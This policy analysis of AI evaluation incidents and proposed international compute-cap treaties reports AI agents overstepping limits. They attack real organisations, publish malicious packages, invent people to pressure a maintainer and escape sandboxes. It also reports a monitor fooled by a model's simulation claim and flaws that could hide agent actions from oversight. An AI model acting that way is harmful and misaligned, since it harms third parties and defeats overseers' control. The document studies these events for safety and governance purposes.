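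OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

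In one case, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning it blamed the set-up more than the models' behaviour. It largely withdrew that judgement in a later, fuller assessment. It also added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs.

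The researchers reran the models from points in the original transcripts, changing the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, but in the reruns it kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added hints that the attack was unauthorised. An unreleased research model had stopped by itself after working out that its target was real, which Anthropic cited in July as an encouraging sign, but it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

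Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. That is probably right, and an open connection is easier to fix than a model's judgement. But evaluators isolate a test because they do not yet know how the model will behave, and when the isolation failed here, they could not rely on the models to stop.

### The British government's 122 runs

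UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge by seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access because real attackers have it and the agents needed to download tools. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, across nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates are rough because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admits that several cases came close to causing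 it.

In some runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to think that the challenge had no legitimate solution. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty instructions explain only part of the misbehaviour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. Its general security system flagged unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff shut down all the runs within an hour.

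The failure in tests run by Britain's AISI complicates the case for limiting an exemption to government evaluators, because AISI is a public body with no model to sell. AISI kept testing after Anthropic halted its own cyber evaluations on 23 July, and two days later Anthropic's Mythos 5 model began targeting real people in AISI's tests.

### What the companies stopped

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work in the summer of 2026. Each pause was in effect a limit, and someone had to define what it covered. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explain the pauses. Some of them affected reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.

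| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from 23 July | Cyber evaluations | Searches of past test records | Internal tests after a brief pause, external ones by 31 August |
| Anthropic, after the July incidents | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Apparently, lower-risk training | Mostly by 31 August, with some environments still paused |
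| OpenAI, from 20 July | ExploitGym, and research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use online tools | A few runs under tighter controls | Case by case |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run | Smaller training runs and evaluations to check behaviour | Largest run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* |
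| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | Attempts by AI agents to break its containment | 1 October |

Anthropic's first pause stopped only safety tests. For up to 39 days, outside testers could not measure the cyber abilities of its unreleased models. During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier that monitors each test live and, if it detects an escape attempt, blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic restarted external tests after drawing up rules for the organisations that run them.

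On 18 August, many research workloads involving OpenAI's Astra model were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The company was moving safety and alignment work first, but that work still had to meet the same security requirements. This seems better than a full exemption for safety work, since the July break-in had also begun as safety work.

The September pause was broader. After a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, OpenAI paused "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the model's escape to 2 September. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day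 pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days, which fits the date of 20 September given in other accounts.

During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents escaped sandboxes (sealed computing environments), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says they found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. The pause covered evaluations that used tools, as this one did, so OpenAI must have either used weaker models or exempted the work, but neither news report identifies the models. An exemption would have been sensible, because the company could hardly have shown that its containment was safe without testing it.

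OpenAI restarted training with no internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October, its review of past activity had led it to notify more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, so the Hugging Face attack was one of many.

The new monitoring would also use a noticeable share of the chips allowed under any cap. In August OpenAI put the overhead at roughly 20 per cent of the compute used for the monitored inference.

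Outsiders had to rely on the companies' own accounts for most of this. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI had slowed down, while Anthropic argued that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training for several weeks.

### How strict tests should be

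There is a good case for tighter rules in tests than in ordinary use because, as Anthropic points out, cyber tests favour persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles. Anthropic now asks outside testers of its unreleased models to work without internet access by default whenever the cyber safeguards are reduced. It also asks them to confirm that each task has a solution, tell the model what is off limits and monitor every run live. Before starting, it wants them to have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* reports that the company has asked California to require monitoring during training and evaluation under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law.

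A developer that stops testing a model still has the model but knows less about it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on those failures.

Anthropic also needed more tests to understand its incidents. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. If Anthropic had stopped cyber testing, it would not have known that the newer models were safer but still not very safe.

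Most of the new rules do little to hinder evaluators. An impossible task can be useful if the evaluator knows it is impossible, and Anthropic has since deliberately added one to its tests. Other rules limit what evaluators can learn. A tester who tells a model to stay off the internet no longer learns whether it would have stayed off anyway, and a test on a sealed network is less like a real attack.

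Simulation can make some of the most dangerous experiments safer. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that allowed cheating, then had another AI model simulate the results of its computer actions. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies, which showed researchers what such training can do without putting anyone at risk. But models may behave differently when they can tell they are in a simulation, and Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply outside one.

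Anthropic tested its new monitors against the incidents, and those that block actions live reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

Tighter rules therefore seem better than a lasting halt. A short halt makes sense when the evaluators do not yet know what went wrong, as in July. It should also cover the training that the tests are meant to check, as OpenAI's September pause did. Otherwise, the developer may keep strengthening a model it has stopped testing. A cap on the number of test runs, like the one-tonne limit on nerve agents, would have helped much less, because AISI's tests went wrong within 122 runs.

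### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone also has to check that companies follow such rules. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

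An evaluator based inside a company could in principle see unreleased models and watch tests as they run, but how much they see depends on what the company agrees to. METR's two investigations show how much those terms can vary.

OpenAI let two METR staff and the Redwood researcher work on its premises for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, far more than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, excluded its own response to the incident from the review and could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes.

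METR also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. One reader of the version posted to the LessWrong forum, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, commented that investigators should have the access and editorial independence of America's air-crash investigators, by law if companies would not offer it. Evaluators with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

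Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. This gives METR a better chance of answering the harder questions it wants such investigations to address, including whether particular training runs produced the behaviour and whether the company's remedies would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

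On 22 October the outside evaluators METR and Redwood reported on a third project, a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems that had found several new vulnerabilities. The Straits Times reported that agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs. A permanently embedded evaluator could have verified them, but all three projects were temporary.

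Under interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023, the Chinese government requires companies to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Regulators can also require a company to explain a model's training data and algorithms, so their access to this information does not depend on the company's invitation. But the measures exclude research and development that is not offered to the public. On their face, they would not have applied to a prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had never planned to release.

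## What proposed limits on frontier AI would allow

A few researchers have drafted agreements that would bind multiple governments, unlike company pauses or national rules. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. Its staff expect that artificial superintelligence, or AI far better than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with today's methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt advances in AI capabilities, possibly for decades. They concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

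### A ban on training that leaves old models running

The draft bans any training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP. For runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, a developer must give its code and data to an international technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing. Runs below $10^{22}$ FLOP need no permission. Further training of models that existed when the agreement took effect has a lower ceiling of $10^{23}$ FLOP.

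These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, and the paper proposing them counts 50 to 100 models above the ceiling by mid-2025. The paper treats direct limits on capability as preferable, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

The draft mainly limits training, so it allows existing models to keep running. A government can use the best model it already has to search satellite images for secret data centres or look for flaws in its own power grid's software. This is probably the draft's most generous provision for monitoring and defence, although the draft does not word it as an exemption.

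Whether an agreement could leave the use of existing models unrestricted depends on how dangerous those models are. Scher and colleagues judged that running the models available in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. They add that if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe during inference, or do much of AI research, an agreement would have to control inference as well. That condition seems closer to being met now that OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra as able to break into strongly defended systems without human direction. If negotiators restricted the use of such models, defenders would need an exemption to keep using the tools they already have.

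### The exemption and the research ban

The draft's express exemption is in Article IV(4), which lets the technical body exempt activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and anything else its director-general deems safe. An exempt project may train above $10^{24}$ FLOP under the body's supervision, or can expect approval for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP. The executive council initially has two members, the United States and China, and either can veto an exemption.

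Without an exemption, a limit on training could restrict some safety evaluations. Evaluators sometimes retrain a model to bring out its most harmful abilities, and the draft counts any process that optimises a model's weights as training.

The exemption is declared and supervised, but the text sets no second ceiling on an exempt model's size and no limit on the number of exempt projects, so the technical body would have to set both case by case. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, required a two-thirds vote of a fifteen-member council, so ten members could have approved an exemption over the objections of both the United States and China. Under the newer rule, either country can stop the other from using an exemption to get ahead, but it can also hold up a harmless project over an unrelated grievance, as members of the Open Skies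 treaty did with aircraft.

A developer needs authorisation to exceed the limits, even for a good purpose. Under Article II, anyone who exceeds them without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. A party to this agreement therefore could not defend an undeclared model by calling it a monitor, the way the Soviet Union defended its radar at Krasnoyarsk for years by calling it a space-tracking station.

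Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI [artificial superintelligence] or undermine verification of compliance". This includes research on better ways of training general-purpose models, some kinds of decentralised training, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. The technical body decides which of this research states must monitor and which they must prohibit.

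The proposal restricts research because a limit on computation becomes weaker as methods improve. It cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP could match one that would have needed $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ at the start. A single idea can also speed this up. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven.

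The exemption in Article IV appears to cover only the training limits, so an exempt safety project must still obey Article VIII. It must also use only methods on an approved list if its training run exceeds $10^{22}$ FLOP. This restriction is awkward for alignment research, which tries to make models reliably pursue what people want, because a promising alignment method may well be a new way of training.

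### A tool for reading a model

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. Many use sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to split the model's internal activity into recognisable parts, such as one that responds to mentions of deceit. Training an autoencoder adjusts its weights, so the draft's definition covers it.

Whether Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in 2024, would need approval depends on how its training is counted. Its more than 400 autoencoders took about 15 per cent of the computation used to train the model Gemma 2 9B, which has about 9 billion weights and learned from 8 trillion tokens. At roughly six FLOP per weight for each token, training the model took $4.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, so the autoencoders took about $6.5 \times 10^{22}$. If they count as one run, the researchers would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. If they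 count separately, they average about $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP each, and the researchers would not have to report them. The definition includes large searches that train many versions of a model with different settings, but it does not specify how to count hundreds of related tools.

The research restrictions would probably allow the autoencoders, since reading a model does not improve it. The researchers' findings could be more of a problem. If they discover why a model loses track of long documents, a developer can use that to train a better one. The technical body could respond by monitoring the research and reviewing its results.

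The draft's list of research it encourages includes medicine, climate modelling and robotics, but not interpretability. The earlier If Anyone Builds It version let states make voluntary contributions for alignment and interpretability research. The draft has no such clause, even though its authors would lift the halt only after alignment researchers had years of success.

### A larger model for cyber defence

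Suppose the United States asks to train a model with $10^{25}$ FLOP to find flaws in its power grid's software. Cyber defence is not among the named exemptions, so the director-general would have to deem the project safe. That would be difficult because a model that finds flaws can also help exploit them. The model would also have to program very well, which is much of what AI research requires.

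China could veto the project, and might want to see a lot of information about it before agreeing not to. Article IV lets the technical body ask for copies of a model during and after a monitored run. Article XIII bars sharing a model with other parties unless its owner agrees, but Article X requires the body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering. Article XIII would probably prevail because it is more specific, but a defence ministry would want the text to settle the point before handing over a model trained to find security flaws in the national grid.

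The United States could instead retrain a model it already had. For a model with 100 billion weights, $10^{23}$ FLOP is enough for about 170 billion tokens of further training, and $10^{22}$ FLOP, which needs no permission, is enough for about 17 billion. Either should be plenty to familiarise the model with the grid's software. But removing a model's refusals takes far less compute than either, so an attacker who had the weights could also do that without permission.

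### Decentralised training that protects privacy

Suppose twenty hospitals in several countries want to train a model to recognise tumours, but privacy law forbids them to pool their scans. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients and sends only the changes in the weights to a coordinator, who averages them and returns the result. If the whole project takes $10^{19}$ FLOP, it is far too small to need approval.

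The *If Anyone Builds It* version restricted research on all "distributed or decentralized training methods". The later draft restricts research only on methods that would allow someone to develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or that are designed to evade the thresholds. It probably wouldn't restrict the hospitals, but it might restrict an engineer who makes their method more efficient.

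Slow communication is the main obstacle to training a large model over the internet. In a standard set-up, groups of chips exchange their changes to the model's weights after every training step. For a model with 10 billion weights, at two bytes each, that means sending 20 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds at one gigabit per second. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method (2023) reduced communication by a factor of 500 in tests with eight groups of chips, which would cut the average to about a third of a second per step. In 2024 Prime Intellect used a related method to train a model of that size on a trillion tokens, with chips on three continents. This took about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, six times the level at which the draft requires approval.

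Such methods could help someone hide a forbidden training run. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. By the draft's figures, one such set would need about two years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP. A hundred sets working together with no loss of efficiency would need about a week. This would be illegal, because the draft treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would have to find a hundred sets that each look lawful on their own.

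Better decentralised training could also defeat one proposed check on larger sites, which is to slow the links between chips until they can run models but cannot train them efficiently. Scher (2025) raised this doubt himself in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an unfinished version of the draft. The technical body could let researchers improve methods for small medical models and monitor any tests on large general ones. That would help somewhat, but a method that reduces communication between hospitals may work just as well between hidden data centres.

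### Two other treaties

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes the same ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP, with no exemption for safety or defence. It would forbid civilian and military users to develop, possess or use anything above the ceiling, so defenders would also lose any existing models that exceed it. Its preamble supports research on ways to monitor hardware without invading privacy, but no article gives monitoring tools special treatment.

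The parties would also negotiate to create an international agency that would study how to control very powerful AI. The agency could lift the cap if it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. The treaty does not specify whether the agency may train models above the cap, though it is hard to see how it could get that evidence otherwise.

Other proposals fill this gap with joint control. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe a plan by the forecaster Tolga Bilge for a joint laboratory that would develop models above $10^{23}$ FLOP and study alignment. The laboratory's own models would be capped at $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

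Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty. Developers that exceed a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Because the treaty would ban nothing in advance, a larger defensive model could go ahead without an exemption if its audits were acceptable.

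The three requests would fare differently under each treaty.

| Request | Scher and colleagues | Miotti | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool for reading models | May need approval, depending on how its training is counted | Lawful, but nobody may have a model above the cap to read | No audit if it is below the threshold |
| Larger model for cyber defence | Needs an exemption that neither the US nor China vetoes | Banned | Allowed if the auditors accept the risk |
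| Decentralised medical training | Allowed, though research on better methods may be restricted | Allowed | No audit if it is below the threshold |

The conditional treaty restricts defenders the least, but it relies on evaluations that the proposal acknowledges are immature. Changing the wording of a question can change a model's score, and nobody can foresee every way a model might cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute has warned that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. If auditors wrongly approve a defensive model, the parties will have a dangerous model that was built without violating the treaty.

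### Why some people want broad exemptions

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that people should speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, from air filtration and vaccines to secure software. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, similarly argues in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that speeding up useful AI applications, such as tools that help people forecast or negotiate, could make a large difference if they arrive before the dangers they address. A cap that holds back protective and dangerous models equally would not give the protective ones this head start.

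This is a good argument for funding defences, but a weaker one for exempting them from a compute cap. Compute caps don't limit air filters or vaccine factories, and a small specialised model may be enough to design a better filter, so only defences that depend on a model above the cap need an exemption.

Buterin's emergency plan has no exemptions. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he considered cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if legal liability for AI harms proved too weak a safeguard. Large AI machines would need new digital signatures from several international bodies every week. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could not keep a favoured defender's machines running without keeping all the others running too. He presumably left out exemptions because someone would have had to decide who deserved them.

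The case for exempting monitors is more direct, because a weak model may fail to catch a strong one. Joshua Engels and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) with games between models of different strengths. They compared the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. They estimated that when the watched model had that lead over the monitor, oversight would succeed 52 per cent of the time in a debate, but only 10 per cent of the time when the task was to find a flaw deliberately hidden in code.

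These were games with artificial rules, so the exact rates may not carry over to real monitoring. But success fell as the gap grew, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to freeze monitors and let other models advance. A cap that works would freeze both, so monitors above the cap would be useful mainly against models trained secretly or by countries outside the agreement.

Finding secret training may not require a very capable model, since a data centre's power supply is visible however capable the model being trained there is. Supporters of an exemption can answer that a cheater with a strong model would use it to plan the concealment. That worry is reasonable, but it seems better addressed by putting a monitoring model under joint control than by letting each government run its own large one.

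Some people also hope that AI systems can do alignment research themselves. If they can, exempting a few strong models could make the halt much shorter. OpenAI once had a team with this goal, and Anthropic still works towards it. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve such hard problems quickly, and that stronger ones would be more dangerous if misaligned. People would also need either to trust the systems or to get useful work from them without trusting them.

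Under the paper's draft, researchers could use existing models for alignment work without an exemption, because this needs only inference. Whether that would be enough depends on how much of the work people can check. An AI system can try thousands of lie detectors on models that researchers have trained to lie, and the results are easy to score. It is much harder to tell whether a detector would catch a system smarter than its makers. Inspectors would also have to determine whether a million AI agents were working on alignment or on better training methods, which the paper describes as much harder than detecting new training.

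### Why others want them narrow

An exempt model would give its owner a head start in a breakout from the agreement. If the United States had used $10^{25}$ FLOP to train a model to defend its power grid, it would have a model at ten times the cap and a team that knew how to make another. It might also already have the chips for another run. By the paper's figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents can perform $10^{24}$ FLOP in under three hours, so inspectors would have little time to react if their equipment did not stop the run automatically.

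A party that wants to leave the agreement must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. It must also show that it will be unable to run models above the thresholds, and giving up those clusters would make that more likely. But the withdrawal article mentions only chips and chip-making machines, not model weights, which fit on a few hard drives. A government that kept a copy of an exempt model would only need to find chips to run it.

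Scher and colleagues accept some risk of breakout even without exemptions. They would rather monitor AI chips than destroy them all, so that people can use existing AI, although destroying them might force a cheater to spend a decade or more rebuilding the industry. They say parties could add stronger safeguards, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, or data centres in third countries. Requiring an exempt project to use a third-country site would make it harder for its sponsor to seize the weights.

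The authors also doubt that defence can generally keep up with attack. Biological weapons may be cheap to use and extremely hard to defend against. Software might eventually become secure, but attackers could have capable models for some time before defenders fix every important vulnerability.

Events in 2026 support that worry, but they also raise doubts about whether a larger model would help. Volunteer maintainers were already struggling to repair the flaws that existing models had found, and a stronger model would add to their backlog by finding more. It might also write better patches, which would help more.

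Supporters of exemptions reply that attackers will not wait, since criminals can download open models and a country outside the agreement may train something stronger. The draft would deny outsiders chips and threaten them if necessary. This would leave attackers with roughly the same old models as defenders if it works, but if it fails, a cap without an exemption would restrict only those who obey it.

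This suggests treating exempt models differently by field. A model for cyber defence can make software safer for everyone who installs the patches, including people in rival countries. Defence against biological weapons would require a model containing extensive information about pathogens, and a leak could do damage that no patch would repair. Article IV(4) gives the technical body enough discretion to approve the cyber defence model and refuse the biodefence one.

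### Whether safety research makes models more capable

The case for generous exemptions is much stronger if safety research can advance without improving AI in general. The evidence that it can is mixed, partly because "safety" covers very different kinds of work.

Safety work and capability work overlap most in training methods. In 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on people's ratings of its answers to make it follow instructions and do less harm. Testers preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The ratings probably taught the small model little new and mostly drew out what it could already do. But a regulator who looked only at results would have had good reason to call this a large gain in capability, and Article VIII might have restricted the research.

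Interpretability has contributed to capability less directly. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), by Daniel Fu and colleagues, introduced an alternative to the transformer. They designed it after testing existing alternatives on small tasks, one of which was based on a mechanism that interpretability researchers had found in transformers. This is evidence that such findings can help developers, but not that they usually help much, since the design has not replaced the transformer.

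*Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, scored a large set of models on general capability and compared those scores with the models' results on safety tests. More capable models did better on many of the tests, including some of ethical knowledge and truthfulness. On others, capability made little difference or made the results worse. For example, more capable models had more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

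These correlations show that a developer could report progress on many "safety" tests just by building a bigger model. An exemption for any project that improves safety scores would therefore be easy to exploit. The correlations do not show that research on truthfulness makes models more capable, as a model may do well on a truthfulness test because it knows more facts, whatever its developers were trying to improve.

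Safety evaluations can also become training material. A hacking test with an automatic scorer measures how well a model can hack, and a developer can use the same scorer in training to reward the model for hacking better. The test is fairly harmless, but a treaty would need to control who may train on it.

Classifiers that block dangerous requests seem the easiest safety tools to separate from restricted AI development, because they leave the main model's weights unchanged and need to be good at only one task. Tools for interpreting a model's internals seem the next easiest. A rule based on whether a project changes how people train general-purpose models would therefore be more useful than one based on whether the project's aim is safety. It would still restrict some of the most important alignment research, because developers eventually have to train a safe model differently from an unsafe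 one.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Limits can also rest on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival states already deter each other from racing for superintelligence, because each can sabotage the other's attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival getting close could escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, and finally to bombing the rival's data centres.

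Similarly, Article XII of the MIRI draft lets parties use cyberattacks, seizures or military force as a last resort against anyone trying to build superintelligence, including states outside the agreement. The draft would concentrate large chip clusters in declared sites, partly so that other countries can watch and disable them more easily.

If deterrence depends on sabotage, protecting a data centre can destabilise it for much the same reason that a missile shield can destabilise nuclear deterrence. Suppose country B has an 80 per cent chance of disabling country A's main AI project today. A starts moving the project into a mountain with its own power station and an isolated network, which will cut B's chance to 20 per cent within a year. B now has a reason to attack this year, even though A's project is not yet dangerous and A may only want to keep out thieves.

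A strong model for cyber defence raises the same problem, because a model that can find intruders in the power grid can also find them in the data centre. Exempting it from the cap would make A's infrastructure safer but weaken B's threat. The MIRI draft does not limit how heavily a party may protect its data centres, although its authors want other parties to be able to disable them.

Leaving data centres exposed to sabotage by rival governments would be a poor solution, because criminals and terrorists could use the same weaknesses to steal the weights of an exempt model. The parties could perhaps allow strong protection against theft but forbid underground sites and air defences, so that destroying the building remained possible. Governments would then have to rely on the threat of bombing rather than malware, which is frightening in a dispute between nuclear powers.

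Critics of MAIM doubt that the deterrent is stable. David Abecassis, one of the MIRI draft's lead authors, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the threat needs clearer red lines. A government can see a missile launch, but it may not notice that a rival's researchers have found a much better training method. It could strike too late, or strike a harmless project by mistake. Sabotage may also cause only a short delay if the developer has copied the weights elsewhere.

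Some of these objections make hardening seem less important. If B cannot tell when to attack, or can delay A by only a few weeks, then a bunker does little to weaken B's threat. Supporters of MAIM can answer that an uncertain threat still deters, because A would risk a very expensive project and possibly a war. They can add that a large underground data centre takes years to build and is hard to hide during construction, which would give the two governments time to negotiate.

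## Verifying that an AI system is only a monitor or a defence

If a treaty lets one government keep a model above the cap for monitoring or defence, other governments will want to know that it is still being used for that purpose a year later. Inspectors have checked similar claims about weapons for decades, but they relied on physical properties that a model does not have.

### A missile and a model

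Missiles are fairly easy to count because they are big. Under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, to make sure that none carried a banned SS-20. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes this practice, which is called portal monitoring. A model's weights are harder to track because they can leave a data centre through a cable or on a drive in somebody's pocket. The chips that run the model are easier to count, as missiles are, so most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with them.

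The United States and Russia could also watch each other destroy weapons. Under START, the United States cut retired B-52 bombers into pieces and left them in the desert for 90 days so that Russia could confirm from satellite photographs that each one had been destroyed. If a government deletes an AI model in front of inspectors, they learn only that one copy is gone, and the government may have kept others.

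A model that patches power-grid software and a model that attacks it may be the same file, so inspectors may not be able to tell what an AI system is for by looking at it, as they often can with a weapon. SALT II, for example, counted any aircraft of a heavy bomber type as a bomber unless it had "functionally related observable differences", such as the lack of a bomb bay, showing that it could not do a bomber's job. Researchers can look inside a model, but according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), their methods do not yet produce conclusive evidence that AI experts in general would accept.

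Unlike a weapon, an AI system may also behave differently when it is inspected. Fujimoto and Benz recount how inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish the SS-20 from the SS-25, which looked identical from outside but was allowed under the INF Treaty. This worked because plutonium emits neutrons whether or not anyone is measuring them. An AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, and Scher (2026) warns in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that evaluators lack techniques that hold up against such models. An owner could also show inspectors a well-behaved version and run a different one after they leave.

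Finally, inspections can reveal secrets. START let the host cover warheads so that inspectors could count them without studying their design. The sensitive part of a model is harder to cover. An inspector might copy the weights, or learn about unpatched flaws in the power grid from a defensive model's output. An information barrier would not help much, because it cannot measure defensive purpose.

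### What inspectors can learn from a data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think any layer could verify compliance by itself if it were complete, but that cheats could probably get round the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress.

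Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking restrictions on AI research. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for checking organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking declared chips, and three for stopping dangerous models and methods from spreading. None is specifically for exempt monitors or defences, but many would apply to them.

Inspectors first have to find the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It had identified the buildings that house 15 per cent of the total, though its search covered only large sites. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly from their cooling equipment. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments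 could find a hidden site with 1,000 chips, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Visiting declared sites is simpler. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. A chip could also prove its rough position by answering signals from servers in known places. A chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that somebody who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from elsewhere. The location of an exempt monitor's chips is also not in dispute, because the owner has already declared it.

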